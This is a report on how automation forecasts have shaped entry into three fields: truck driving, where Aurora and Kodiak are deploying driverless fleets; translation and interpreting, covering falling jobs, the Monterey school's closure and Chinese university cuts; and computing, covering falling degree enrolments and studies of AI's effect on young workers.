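Aurora (2026) announced a second fleet with no one behind the wheel, on a different make of truck, in its results for the second quarter of 2026. It said it would have 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year, all already booked by customers, but didn't say how many were already running. The new equipment should cost half as much as the old, and the firm that installs it was due to be equipping trucks at a rate of 1,000 a year in October. Aurora also reported hundreds of thousands of driverless miles without a collision that it attributed to its system. Its business is still tiny, with quarterly revenue of $2 million and a loss of $270 million, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work*.

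Its rival Kodiak first ran trucks without drivers off the highways. By the third quarter of 2025, the oilfield supplier Atlas Energy Solutions was running ten Kodiak trucks without drivers, as Heavy Duty Trucking reported. In late September 2026, Kodiak's trucks between Dallas and Houston still had safety observers, whom the company planned to remove by the end of the year, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026). Three weeks earlier, Kodiak had said its safety case for long-haul driving, the formal argument that the trucks are safe enough, was 93% complete, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026).

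A driverless truck doesn't have to stop after 11 hours on the road, as a human driver does, so it might do the work of two people. If Aurora reaches its target, its 200 trucks would replace about 400 drivers, or 0.02% of the occupation. So the 2016 and 2017 forecasts that implied large job losses by now were much too early. If 1,000 driverless trucks were added each year, replacing the 294,000 drivers on Viscelli's list would take well over a century.

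Production will probably rise above that rate, however. Aurora has gone from five trucks to a planned 200 in little more than a year, and one carrier, Hirschbach, has agreed to take 500. Motor trucks also spread slowly at first, then multiplied about a hundredfold in the 1910s.

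## Translators and interpreters: when the forecast is partly right

Machines already do much of the work of translation, whereas driverless trucks still carry very little freight. The companies and freelancers who answered ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* use machine translation in more than half of their professional work. A student who avoids translation today is reacting partly to a forecast and partly to a change that has already happened, so a fall in entry may be sensible. Entry could still fall too far, or fall in the wrong kinds of training.

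Translators work with written text, and interpreters with speech or sign language. Software has taken over much more translation than interpreting, but American statistics combine the two occupations, which obscures the difference.

### Forecasts from 2016 onwards

People have been predicting machine translation since an IBM computer demonstrated it in 1954. Frey writes in an essay for the Convoco foundation that the early optimism ended in 1966, when an influential report cast doubt on the technology's feasibility and led to cuts in research funding.

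Google's switch to neural networks in 2016 and 2017 revived the predictions. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when AI would translate about as well as an untrained person fluent in both languages. The median answer was 2024, which now looks about right. Google's first use of the transformer, the neural network design behind ChatGPT, was in translation, in 2017. As Slow Boring's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* points out, translators had therefore competed with this kind of AI for years before other office workers began to worry about it.

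Meanwhile, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected in October 2017 that the number of jobs for translators and interpreters would grow by 18%, from 68,200 in 2016 to 80,300 in 2026, according to Slator, a news site for the language industry. The projected growth across all occupations was 7%. A student could therefore have read one forecast that machines would soon translate competently and another that demand for translators would grow unusually fast.

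Warnings about jobs became much more common after ChatGPT came out. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI rated interpreters and translators as highly exposed to language models, though they did not claim that AI would do the whole job. Early in 2024, the language-learning company Duolingo became a prominent example of a firm replacing translators with AI. By then, translators often appeared near the top of media lists of doomed jobs, according to Michigan Public's *If AI is so good, why are there still so many jobs* (2024). Lightcast's *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* (2023), however, found that the number of American job adverts for translators had held steady.

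### Jobs and pay in the United States

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes one count of employees and another that includes the self-employed.

| Year | Employees | All jobs, including self-employed |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 18,600 | – |
| 2011 | 47,950 | – |
| 2016 | – | 68,200 |
| 2021 | 52,170 | – |
| 2023 | 51,560 | 78,300 |
| 2024 | – | 75,300 |
| 2025 | – | 73,900 |

The employee counts come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* and the same survey's editions for 2011, 2021 and 2023. The wider counts come from Slator, O*NET OnLine's *Colorado Employment Trends* and the Bureau's *Interpreters and Translators*.

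The number of employees grew by about 11% a year between 2002 and 2011, and by less than 1% a year over the following decade. Yet the total number of jobs kept pace with the official 2017 forecast until 2023. Steady growth towards the forecast figure of 80,300 would have meant about 76,700 jobs that year, and there were 78,300. The total then fell by nearly 6% over the next two years.

Freelancers seem to account for all of that fall. Slator gives the self-employed share as 32% in 2023, and the bureau puts it at 28% in 2025. By those figures, the number of freelancers fell by roughly a sixth, from about 25,100 to 20,700, while the number of employees stayed at about 53,200. The bureau revises its estimates between editions, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. But it makes sense that freelancers would lose work first, because clients can stop using them without dismissing anyone.

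Pay has also fallen relative to that of other workers. In 2016 the median interpreter or translator earned 25% more than the median American worker, and in 2025 18% more. Wagedex, a site that compiles official pay data, calculates that the median for interpreters and translators rose by 16.1% between 2019 and 2025, compared with 24.5% for the median occupation. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, a newsletter from June 2026, puts translators' typical pay below the average for the whole economy. Translators can earn more than the median worker but less than the average because very high earners pull the average well above the median.

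Translators' employment and relative pay have therefore fallen together. If the main cause were people avoiding the occupation, employers would have had to pay an obsolescence rent, as they may have done for horse-team drivers in 1919. The fall in relative pay suggests that clients need fewer translators, or need them for less valuable work.

The bureau still projects 2% growth between 2025 and 2035, to 75,400 jobs. It expects immigration, trade and sign-language video services to support demand, and it considers machine output worse than human work in most cases. The projection depends on the recent decline stopping. If jobs kept falling at the 2023–2025 rate, about 55,000 would remain in 2035.

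### Where people used Google Translate

*Lost in translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) is the main study of how machine translation has affected translators. It compares 695 local labour markets in the United States after Google released Translate as a phone app in 2010. It measures each area's use of Google Translate by how often people there searched for it, and tests whether the number of translators grew more slowly where use rose most.

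According to Coconote's *AI Impact on Translation Jobs* (2025), a set of notes on the research, each 1% increase in the use of machine translation lowered the growth of translator employment by 0.7 percentage points. If use grew 10% more in one city than in another, the number of translators in the first city would grow 7 percentage points less. Frey estimates that employers would otherwise have created about 28,000 more translator jobs between 2010 and 2023. With those jobs, the occupation would have been more than a third larger than the 78,300 jobs that existed in 2023.

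Some other factor could cause a city to have both more searches and fewer translators. To address this, Llanos-Paredes and Frey used an instrumental variable, something that changes how much people use Google Translate but should not affect translators' jobs in any other way. They also ran placebo tests, and both checks supported the result.

wxrks' *Is Google Translate replacing translators*, from a company that sells translation technology, objects that the people who search for Google Translate are mostly consumers. Businesses buy most professional translation through agencies and long contracts, and a tourist reading a menu takes no work from anyone. This is a fair criticism of the measure, but it doesn't explain why translator employment grew more slowly in the places with more searches. Immigration would tend to hide the effect, since an area with many new arrivals should have more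 searches and more work for interpreters.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its national size. Translators can work for clients anywhere, so a company in Boston that switches to Google Translate may take work from a freelancer in Ohio, and the local comparison would miss that loss. But if work only moved between cities, the comparison would exaggerate the national loss, as may also happen in Salman's study of truck drivers. Most of the study period came before ChatGPT, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of language models.

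Online marketplaces provide some of the missing evidence. *AI-Driven Labor Substitution* found that the introduction of Google's neural translation system reduced the number of translation jobs people completed on a large freelance platform, both overall and for individual translators. The Financial Times newsletter reports that new translation projects on the major platforms fell by almost 50% in the two years after ChatGPT's release. Research summarised in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) found that demand for writing and translation fell most for short jobs, the kind beginners are most likely to get.

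### Less money for checking a machine's work

Many translators now do "post-editing", which means correcting a machine's draft. Agencies expect it to be much quicker than translating from scratch, so they pay less for it. Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles into Czech, told the Financial Times that one big agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it switched to post-editing. He would have to work more than three times as fast to earn the same. Another translator said agencies in her field had cut their rates by about half.

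Thorough checking can take longer than translating, because the editor has to compare every sentence with the original. Many experienced translators told the newspaper that they refuse editing work, and people with less skill are taking it on. More companies are also starting to publish machine translations without any editing.

Surveys show the same unhappiness, though unhappy people are more likely to answer them. *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a survey of 787 people by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, in which 36% of translators said they had lost work to AI. In the ELIS survey, almost one freelancer in four was considering giving up freelancing. ELIS Research warns that the survey's answers are opinions, influenced by the mood of the market, and that they come mainly from freelancers and small companies, which have suffered more than large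 international firms.

The number of translators in China is still growing, although the industry's output fell in 2025. *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (樊, 2026) reports a talk by Peng Tianyang, who heads the translation school at Beijing International Studies University. Peng put the workforce at about 6.9 million people, growing by 0.9% a year. Machines alone now handle nearly 30% of companies' translation tasks, and people edit a machine draft for another 40%. The output figure leaves out technology firms that sell AI translation, so customers may well be buying more translation while paying translators less for it.

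### Fewer language students, for several reasons

No central system like the radiology match records everyone who starts training as a translator, and many translators studied something else, so the nearest substitute is enrolment in language courses. In the United States, according to the Modern Language Association, college language enrolments fell by 16.6% between 2016 and 2021, to about 29% below their 2009 peak. The decline began well before neural translation arrived, and these figures all predate ChatGPT. Enrolments have continued to fall since, and AAC&U's *Lost in Translation* (2026) describes some of the largest falls on record. Most of these students were never going to be translators, so the figures measure interest in languages better than entry to the profession.

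British universities have had fewer potential language students for two decades. In 2004 the government let pupils in England drop languages at 14. The share of pupils taking a language exam at 16 fell from about three-quarters in 2002 to about two-fifths in 2011. AI can't have caused that decline, though it may give today's pupils another reason to drop languages. The Association of Translation Companies' *Universities hold the key to reversing the UK's language crisis* describes a report in which three British professional bodies urge universities to protect their language courses. These bodies have an interest in a steady supply of linguists, because their members are linguists or hire them.

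European universities also told ELIS Research that they were worried about falling student numbers and shrinking budgets. Like the companies and freelancers, they blamed the indiscriminate use of AI. Translation degrees in Europe depend more directly on the profession than general language degrees do, so AI is a more plausible cause of their falling enrolment, but the survey didn't measure how much AI contributed to it.

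### Why the Monterey school closed

The best-known closure is that of the Middlebury Institute of International Studies at Monterey, a graduate school in California founded in 1955 that has long supplied interpreters to the Olympic Games. In August 2025 its owner, Middlebury College in Vermont, decided to end the institute's residential degrees by the summer of 2027. According to 樊, many people in the language industry saw AI as the main cause.

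In *Middlebury to conclude graduate programs in Monterey, California*, the college's president, Baucom, called the closure "a financial decision" and did not mention AI. He described 15 years of fluctuating enrolment, a steep fall after the pandemic and several years of large deficits. A four-year rescue plan had missed its targets in the first year. The parent college was also short of money. *What will it mean to close the Institute* (The Middlebury Campus, 2025) reports that the college had already cut employees' retirement benefits that spring, and that Baucom told the faculty that closing the Monterey programmes would help balance the budget.

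The school's money problems began before ChatGPT. Its dean, Jeff Dayton-Johnson, told Rasmusson, in *Inside the Fight to Save Middlebury Institute of International Studies*, that he learned about them on his second day in the job, in 2014. The finances were improving until the pandemic. Rasmusson lists students' worries about AI as one possible reason for the decline since then, along with fewer foreign visitors. The sharpest drop in foreign students that he cites, 20% in spring 2026, came after the decision. Discounts were another sign of weak demand. Monterey County Now reports that the share of Chinese translation and interpreting students on scholarships rose from 14% in 2019 to 27% in 2024, when the school badly needed students who paid in full.

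The sale of the Monterey campus makes AI even less convincing as the main cause. Soka University of America bought the campus and plans to start teaching there in autumn 2027 (Soka University of America, 2026). Six of the ten in-person degrees it is keeping are in translation, interpreting or managing translation projects. The degrees it is dropping include environmental policy, which machine translation doesn't threaten. Fear of AI may still have reduced applications at Monterey.

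### Universities where AI is the usual explanation

China has had more closures, and people there more often attribute them to AI. *这是今年跌得最惨的专业* (马, 2026) lists some of them. In 2025 Beijing Language and Culture University stopped admitting students to seven master's tracks in translation, and East China Normal University stopped admitting undergraduates in translation and German. The University of Science and Technology of China plans to end its English degree. Ding Changfa, an economist at Xiamen University, calls such adjustments an inevitable response to AI.

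The employment figures in the same article are less dramatic. Of the language students who graduated in 2023, 84.5% had a job or further study lined up, 1.9 percentage points below the national rate, and they earned less than the average graduate. They had chosen their subject years before ChatGPT and looked for work just after its release, so a gap of that size is probably due more to older weaknesses in the job market than to AI. Government priorities matter as well. *University programmes are disappearing as new AI-focused courses emerge* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes Chinese universities steering students towards AI, robotics and semiconductors. Language departments would have lost places to those subjects even if machines translated badly.

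Similarly, Bar-Ilan University in Israel has closed its translation department. *אפקט ה-AI* (וינרב, 2026) treats this as the first of many closures that AI will cause.

### Why a closed course is harder to replace

A course that stays open when students lose interest can take more of them as soon as interest returns. A university that closes the course loses its teachers and approvals, and has to obtain both again before it can train anyone. Suppose a course normally takes 20 students a year, and applications fall by half for three years and then recover. If the university keeps the course open, 30 fewer people train. If it closes the course at the start and needs another three years to reopen it after interest recovers, 120 fewer people train.

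Closing a department also turns a partial fall in interest into a complete loss of training. A department with ten students may cost nearly as much to run as one with twenty, so the university may close it even though ten people a year still want to enter the profession and could find work. Some will train elsewhere, but only if another school nearby teaches their language.

Monterey's two-year degrees will miss a year of new students even though a buyer turned up quickly. The school stopped accepting applications for them in autumn 2025, after that year's students had started, and Soka's first students begin in autumn 2027. Nobody will therefore start a two-year degree in 2026 or finish one in 2028. Soka also needs each state's permission to teach people there online. For now, according to Soka University of America's *Apply to the Monterey Institute*, only students who live in California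 or outside the United States can take its online degrees. Middlebury has decided to end its own remaining online master's degrees in 2027.

Monterey County Now reports that the new school will teach interpreting only in Chinese and Spanish. Korean, French and Japanese are among the languages it is dropping. A degree for interpreters who work with diplomats and executives will accept all languages, but only if an employer pays. Andrea Hofmann-Miller, who ran the interpreting degrees, told Rasmusson that no other American school offered seven languages. Students can still train in Canada or Europe, which limits the damage to supply, but training will be harder to get for people who can't move abroad.

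### Where interpreters may be scarce

Relative pay has fallen across the occupation, so there is no sign of a general shortage at current pay. Some kinds of interpreting may be exceptions. Court interpreters went on strike in several American states in 2023, and some won raises, according to Slator. Most states require court interpreters to be certified, so courts can't easily replace them, and software can't be certified. The raises show that these interpreters had bargaining power, which is consistent with a shortage but doesn't prove one, since courts may have been paying too little for years.

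In sign language interpreting, the worry is who will replace current interpreters. A 2025 Michigan survey, summarised in Maryland ODHH's *References*, found that about a third of interpreters were over 51, 68% had at least ten years' experience, and nearly a quarter expected to leave within ten years. That is slow turnover compared with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' forecast for interpreters and translators together, which is about 6,000 openings a year, or 8% of jobs in these occupations, mostly to replace people who leave. The Michigan interpreters' ages are more worrying than their plans to leave, because they suggest that few young people are joining while the bureau expects demand to grow.

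Demand for medical and conference interpreting has held up better than demand for written translation, but it isn't safe. The ELIS survey cites outside research showing that companies specialising in interpreting and audiovisual work are thriving. In 虎嗅's *年轻译员的窄路* (2026), a translation company founder called Anna said that top medical interpreters in China can charge direct clients 8,000 yuan a day, but that cheap AI subtitles had helped to reduce interpreting orders by at least 20%. Students who start a two-year interpreting degree in 2027 will graduate in 2029 and compete with the speech translation available then.

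International organisations still need linguists, and they have lost one source of them. The Monterey school was the only one in the United States with an agreement to train language staff for the United Nations, according to the Wikipedia article *Middlebury Institute of International Studies at Monterey*. In the ELIS survey, language departments in national agencies and private companies reported much smaller teams than a year earlier. Those in international public bodies reported no significant cuts, but very few of them took part. The European Commission has helped produce guides that promote language careers to students, teachers and parents, so it evidently wants more applicants in future, but this doesn't show that posts are unfilled today.

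Less common languages are the hardest case. Peng says AI still handles languages with little training data poorly. Those languages also have the fewest students, so a university in financial trouble usually closes their courses first. Machines translate most of the languages Monterey is losing well, but those languages still matter for interpreting in negotiations and courts.

### How beginners become experts

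Translators used to learn by doing large amounts of simple, low-paid work. 虎嗅 describes how this has become harder in China. Clients want people with years of experience, but the simple jobs that used to provide it have gone to machines or pay very little. One young man with a talent for interpreting took a job in user experience instead. The account covers only four people, but the marketplace data also show that short jobs have declined most. Software companies have also cut back on entry-level work.

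In an invented example, a country has 1,000 expert translators, and 5% leave each year. One beginner in four becomes an expert, after eight years of paid practice, so the country needs 200 beginners a year to replace the 50 experts who leave. Then AI takes over 60% of the simple work that beginners practise on, and only 80 people a year can start. The number of experts stays the same for eight years, because people who began earlier are still qualifying. After that, only 20 new experts qualify each year, and after another ten years about 760 experts are left.

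Whether 760 is too few depends on demand. If AI has also reduced the need for experts by a quarter over those 18 years, there is no shortage. If the need has stayed the same, the country is 240 experts short and will take at least eight years to train more. It is too early to tell which is happening, since most of the beginners' work disappeared after 2022.

Post-editing might replace some of the lost practice. The Financial Times newsletter describes less experienced people moving into post-editing, so beginners can still find paid work. But correcting machine translations quickly for low pay may teach them less than translating a text themselves and having an expert correct it. Schools could provide more practice through internships and supervised projects, though somebody would have to pay for work that clients used to fund.

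### How far should entry fall?

A small decline in jobs can justify a large fall in entry. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects 6,000 openings a year, of which only 150 come from growth and the rest from replacing workers who leave. If the number of jobs instead kept shrinking at the 2023–2025 rate, about 2,100 jobs would disappear each year, leaving room for about 3,750 newcomers, more than a third fewer than the bureau expects. If it shrank by 8% a year, there would be no room for newcomers. By these figures, the fall in American language enrolments doesn't look excessive, even if every student had wanted to translate.

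In *AI来了，不止外语专业会消失*, the Peking University professor 马 (2026) argues that universities must shrink or reorganise their language departments because their graduates may go straight into unemployment. Chinese universities have made such changes before, he notes. After 1949, students of English had to switch to Russian, and demand later swung back to English. Frey's research supports his argument for jobs beyond translation. The number of job adverts asking for Spanish, Chinese, German, French or Japanese grew much more slowly in areas that used machine translation heavily. If universities kept every course open, they would be charging students for skills that fewer employers want.

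The same professor accepts that top specialists are still hard to find. Peng, whose own school depends on students wanting to be translators, adds that no reputable publisher prints a machine's draft unedited and that diplomacy will still need skilled people. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) also describes a growing range of jobs for linguists who understand the technology. Some universities are adapting their courses accordingly. Wuhan Textile University has merged its language and media schools, and others combine a language with law, trade or emergency management.

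The case for cutting courses is strongest for general degrees that prepare many students for routine written translation, and weaker for courses in interpreting or in languages that only one or two schools teach. These smaller courses train few people, so keeping them open would add little to any surplus of translators. Once closed, they would need new teachers to reopen.

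## Computing degrees and apprenticeships: choices since ChatGPT

Computing courses had been growing before ChatGPT came out, unlike language courses, which had been losing students for years. Fortune (2026) describes computer science as one of the safest bets in American higher education for more than a decade. The number of bachelor's degrees in computer and information sciences more than doubled, from 51,696 in 2013–14 to 112,720 in 2022–23, according to Hakia's *Computer Science Enrollment Drops 15%*. Enrolment is now falling in both the United States and Britain, and many people blame AI. Most of the students who decided against computing would still be at university if they had enrolled, so nobody can yet tell whether they chose well.

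### The fall in the United States

The National Student Clearinghouse, a non-profit, collects enrolment records from nearly all American colleges. This table shows how the number of students in computer and information science changed from a year earlier.

| Term | Four-year colleges | Two-year colleges | Graduate programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall 2025 | −8.1% | – | −14.0% |
| Spring 2026 | −8.4% | −11.2% | – |
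| Fall 2026 (preliminary) | −12.4% | −12.3% | −10.4% |

If the preliminary figure for fall 2026 holds, four-year colleges have lost about a fifth of their computing students in two years, while the total number of undergraduates has grown slightly. The figures come from the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Final Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) and *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), the National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* (2026), and the Independent on Saturday's *Fewer students choose computer science*. Fortune gives the fall 2025 drop as 3.6%, but that figure covers only colleges that mainly award two-year degrees and also offer some bachelor's degrees.

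Enrolment is an imperfect measure of entry because it includes students in every year of a degree and falls when a large class graduates. The Computing Research Association's *Bachelor's Programs*, based on a survey of university departments, reports new majors separately from total enrolment. The 83 departments and schools that have reported every year since 2020 took on 23,712 new computer science majors in 2024 and 20,664 in 2025, a fall of 12.9%. Their total enrolment fell by 4.1%, partly because about 3,700 more students graduated in 2025 than in 2024.

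Some of these students have probably moved to a neighbouring subject. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* also reports on a larger sample covering all computing majors, in which the number of new bachelor's students rose by 1.2%. By fall 2025, nearly 80,000 students were taking data science or data analytics, according to the National Student Clearinghouse. The federal classification puts those degrees outside computer science, so students who choose them appear to have given up computing.

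Enrolment can also fall because universities limit places. Computer science enrolment across the University of California fell by 6% in 2025, the first fall since the dot-com crash of the early 2000s, but California Magazine attributes Berkeley's share of the fall to a shortage of places. Enrolment grew only at the San Diego campus, which had launched a major in AI, according to Government Technology's *CS Majors Decline at UC for First Time Since Early 2000s*. The drop in graduate enrolment is even harder to link to forecasts about AI, because many graduate students come from abroad and the Computing Research Association lists visa problems among the causes of the drop.

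Even so, the fall is too widespread for these explanations to account for all of it. MarketWatch (2026) reports that the number of computer science undergraduates at the University of Tennessee grew from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then fell 17% in a year. Carleton College in Minnesota has 73 computer science majors in their final year and 34 in the year below.

### Britain: a record, then two years of decline

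British students at first became more interested in computing after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. By June 2023, British 18-year-olds had made 94,870 applications for computing courses, a third more than two years earlier, according to *UK 18-year-olds make record number of applications for computing courses* (2023) by UCAS, which handles university applications. ITPro's *Record computing degree applications driven by AI interest, says BCS* reports that the professional body BCS attributed the increase to interest in AI. Applications had already risen quickly the year before, so AI was probably only part of the reason.

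According to BCS, the number of British students starting a computing degree fell by 3%, from 32,710 in 2024 to 31,670 in 2025, which was still the second-highest total on record. Among 18-year-olds it fell by 9%, the first decline in seven years, while the number starting any degree rose by 3.5%. Without information technology courses, whose intake rose from 700 to 1,620, the total would have fallen by 6%. Most of the students on those courses were older than 18.

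AI degrees gained 345 people, a rise of 42%, while computer science lost 1,670. Students switching to AI degrees therefore can't explain most of the decline in computer science.

Computing had the largest fall of any subject in the next round of applications. By January 2026 it had received 13,960 fewer applications than a year earlier (UCAS, 2026). *30 June Deadline 2026* reports that the gap had narrowed to 10,210 by the end of June (Jordan and Grant, 2026). Each person can apply for up to five courses, so the June figure could represent as few as about 2,000 people. Computing applications fell even though the total number of applicants rose by 4.6%.

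Younger pupils are losing interest as well. Fewer took the computing GCSE, an exam usually sat at 16, in summer 2026, and the head of one exam board warned that AI may put pupils off, according to Tes' *AI may repel students from taking GCSE computing, exam board boss warns* (2026). Most of these pupils had chosen their subjects two or three years earlier.

### What students heard

At a summit in Dubai in February 2024, Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued that the usual advice to have children learn computer science was now almost the opposite of what they needed, because people would soon program computers in ordinary language. Huang later complained that Geoffrey Hinton's similar advice about radiology had scared people away from that field. In March 2025 Amjad Masad, head of the coding company Replit, said he no longer thought people should learn to code.

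In March 2025, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and nearly all of it within a year. In May he turned from AI's capabilities to its effect on employment, telling the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%.

Students could also find experts who disagreed. The computer scientist Andrew Ng called the advice not to learn programming some of the worst career advice ever given. In 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that jobs for software developers and testers would grow by 15% between 2024 and 2034.

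Amodei's warning came too late to explain the first falls. Most British students starting in autumn 2025 had applied by January 2025, four months before his Axios interview. The number of bachelor's degrees in computer science at Stanford fell by 70, or almost 14%, in 2026 (Bensen, 2026, *Fewer computer science students graduate from Stanford. What comes next?*). Most of those graduates would have had to choose their major by 2024. Huang's advice came early enough to influence their choice, but so did a lot of bad news about jobs.

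Carleton is a closer test of what happened around the time of Amodei's warning, because students there must choose a major by the end of their second year. The 73 final-year students had to decide by spring 2025, just before or around the time of the warning, and the 34 in the year below had to decide by spring 2026. The number fell by more than half, as one would expect if the warning had a strong effect. But a single small college is weak evidence, and by 2026 students had also seen another year of poor hiring and much better coding software.

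### A job market already weak for beginners

Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and began large layoffs in 2022, after interest rates rose. In 2023, 6.1% of recent American graduates in computer science and 7.5% in computer engineering were unemployed, compared with about 3% in art history, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *The Labor Market for Recent College Graduates* (2025). AI coding tools were much less capable then, so AI is unlikely to have caused most of that unemployment.

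News about computing jobs has stayed bad. In August 2025 a New York Times headline described student coders looking for work at Chipotle, a fast-food chain. A year later, ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) reported that hiring of entry-level developers had slowed. AlgeriaTech counts more than 120,000 technology jobs cut in 2026, with companies including Meta and Google citing their spending on AI as one reason.

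In a cobweb cycle, weak hiring alone would be enough to drive students away. Computer science enrolment fell after the dot-com crash, when hardly anyone expected software to replace programmers, and recovered once hiring did. The current decline also follows a long boom that produced record numbers of graduates, which is when Freeman's model predicts a fall.

Students' choices of other subjects provide some evidence for each explanation. Goldman Sachs economist Pierfrancesco Mei matched more than 180 college majors with the jobs their graduates do, then scored those jobs for automation risk. Enrolment grew by about 3% on average in the low-risk fields, according to BeInCrypto's *Students are Ditching Computer Science as AI Job Fears Grow*. Computer science was among the riskiest fields. Students may be avoiding subjects because they fear automation, but they may also be following current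 jobs, since the low-risk fields include healthcare, where employers have been hiring steadily.

A general fear of AI explains British applications less well. *What to expect for results day and Clearing 2026* (Smart and Richards, 2026) reports that applications rose by 11% for mathematics and 8.7% for law. People often list legal work among the jobs most exposed to AI, and Mei's scores put statistics alongside computer science. Applications for languages and design fell, as we would expect if students were avoiding what AI visibly does well. Students may be worried about particular skills, such as coding and translating, rather than about every office job.

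Stanford economist Jacob Light, one of the first to notice the American decline, told reporters that it "could be related to AI" but had several possible causes. One is that AI has changed how students do their coursework, which could affect their choice of subject even if they never think about jobs.

### Did AI reduce the number of jobs for beginners?

If AI is already taking beginners' jobs, the weak job market is partly the automation that was forecast. The best-known evidence is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. It uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for millions of American workers, to compare age groups in occupations with different exposure to AI. Between late 2022 and mid-2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. The number of software developers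 of that age fell by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for changes that affected a whole company, so company-wide hiring freezes cannot explain this result. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and did not appear where they mostly use it to assist their own work.

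The main objection is that other causes affected software jobs in particular. Companies that had hired too many developers during the pandemic could have cut back on beginners while continuing to recruit in other departments. From 2022, American tax law also made companies spread the deduction for software development over several years, which raised the cost of employing developers. Controlling for company-wide changes rules out neither explanation. The timing also raises doubts about ChatGPT as the cause, because young developers' employment peaked around ChatGPT's launch, before companies could have reorganised their work around it.

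Pandemic hiring and the tax rule have become less convincing explanations for the weak hiring of entry-level developers. Congress restored the immediate deduction for software development done in the United States in July 2025, yet hiring was still weak a year later. The pandemic's excess hiring took place more than four years ago.

*Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues, 2025) found no clear disruption across the American workforce as a whole. This doesn't contradict the payroll study, because workers in their early twenties in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce. *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), by Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers but some signs that employers were hiring fewer young ones. This would happen if companies kept their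 existing staff but left entry-level jobs unfilled.

Salman suggests that when the number of young workers in an occupation falls, part of the decline may come from workers staying away. This can't be the main explanation for software. The 83 departments in the Computing Research Association's sample awarded 48.5% more computer science degrees in 2025 than in 2020, so there were many more qualified beginners while the number in work was falling. Some graduates may have chosen another occupation, but the unemployment figures suggest that many wanted computing jobs and couldn't find them.

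Pay data are less useful for deciding between the two explanations, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in pay growth between exposed and other occupations. That could be because the number of jobs and the number of people who want them both fell, or because employers are usually reluctant to cut pay.

### Swiss teenagers after ChatGPT's launch

American and British enrolment figures can't separate the effect of beliefs about AI from the effect of the job market, but a study of Swiss apprenticeships comes closer to doing so. About two-thirds of young people in Switzerland train through an apprenticeship, which combines paid work with school, and they usually choose an occupation at about 15. Many look for vacancies on a national website, so a change in beliefs can show up in their searches within days, long before it could affect the number of qualified workers.

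Goller, Gschwendt and Wolter (2023), in *This time it's different*, used ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 as a natural experiment. Teenagers could not have planned their apprenticeship searches around the launch, and Swiss employers had no time to change how many apprentices they wanted. A sudden drop in searches below the usual pattern would therefore suggest that teenagers had changed their minds.

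Searches fell sharply and stayed low. The fall was largest for occupations that require a lot of thinking and good language skills. It was no larger for routine work than for other work. Interest fell more in occupations that experts had rated as fairly safe from automation than in those they had rated as risky.

Teenagers therefore seem to have reacted to what ChatGPT could do rather than to the published risk scores. Anyone who tried ChatGPT could see that machines now handled language far better than those scores assumed. Similarly, Salman found that truck licensing fell after people heard about real robotaxis.

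However, a fall in searches doesn't show that teenagers chose different jobs. They still had to do something after school, and they could have searched less often or used other websites before applying for the same jobs. Employers also decide how many apprenticeships to offer, so, as in radiology, fewer applicants need not mean fewer trainees. The study is good evidence that the launch of a new machine can change young people's interest in an occupation, but it can't show how many fewer apprentices started, or how much of the fall in computing degrees has the same cause.

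### Telling workers their risk

Another way to isolate the effect of beliefs is to give information to a randomly chosen group and not to others. Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner did this in a survey of German adults, reported in *Automatability of Occupations, Workers' Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train* (2023). Respondents tended to underestimate how easily machines could do their jobs, especially those whose risk of automation was high. The researchers told a random group how automatable their own occupations were.

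The information made people more worried about their careers and more likely to expect their work to change. Among those in highly automatable occupations, it also raised the share willing to take further training by five percentage points. This closed much of the gap with people in safer occupations, who had been more willing to train.

*The Impact of Fear of Automation* (2022), by Marta Golin and Christopher Rauh, reports that American workers who thought their jobs were easier to automate were more likely to intend to retrain or change occupation. This correlation can't show that fear caused the plans, because people who already want to leave a job may also be more pessimistic about it.

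A forecast can therefore increase or reduce training, depending on who hears it. Workers who already have an occupation may respond by learning more, like the worried truck drivers who planned to get extra endorsements, while students who have not yet committed to a field can choose another subject. The German survey measured willingness to train, and some people who say they are willing will never enrol.

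### How many students have changed their plans

Surveys can give a rough idea of how common such reactions are. In 2025, Prospects at Jisc, a British careers service, surveyed more than 4,000 students and graduates. Rea and Burke (2025) report in *Careers services can help students avoid making decisions based on AI fears* that one student in ten had changed career path because of AI. Most of them feared that machines would take over the work they had planned to do, often mentioning coding, but also design, law and film. Others changed their plans in order to work with AI. In Gallup's American survey, a larger share, 16%, had changed their major, but that is a different and often smaller step than changing career path.

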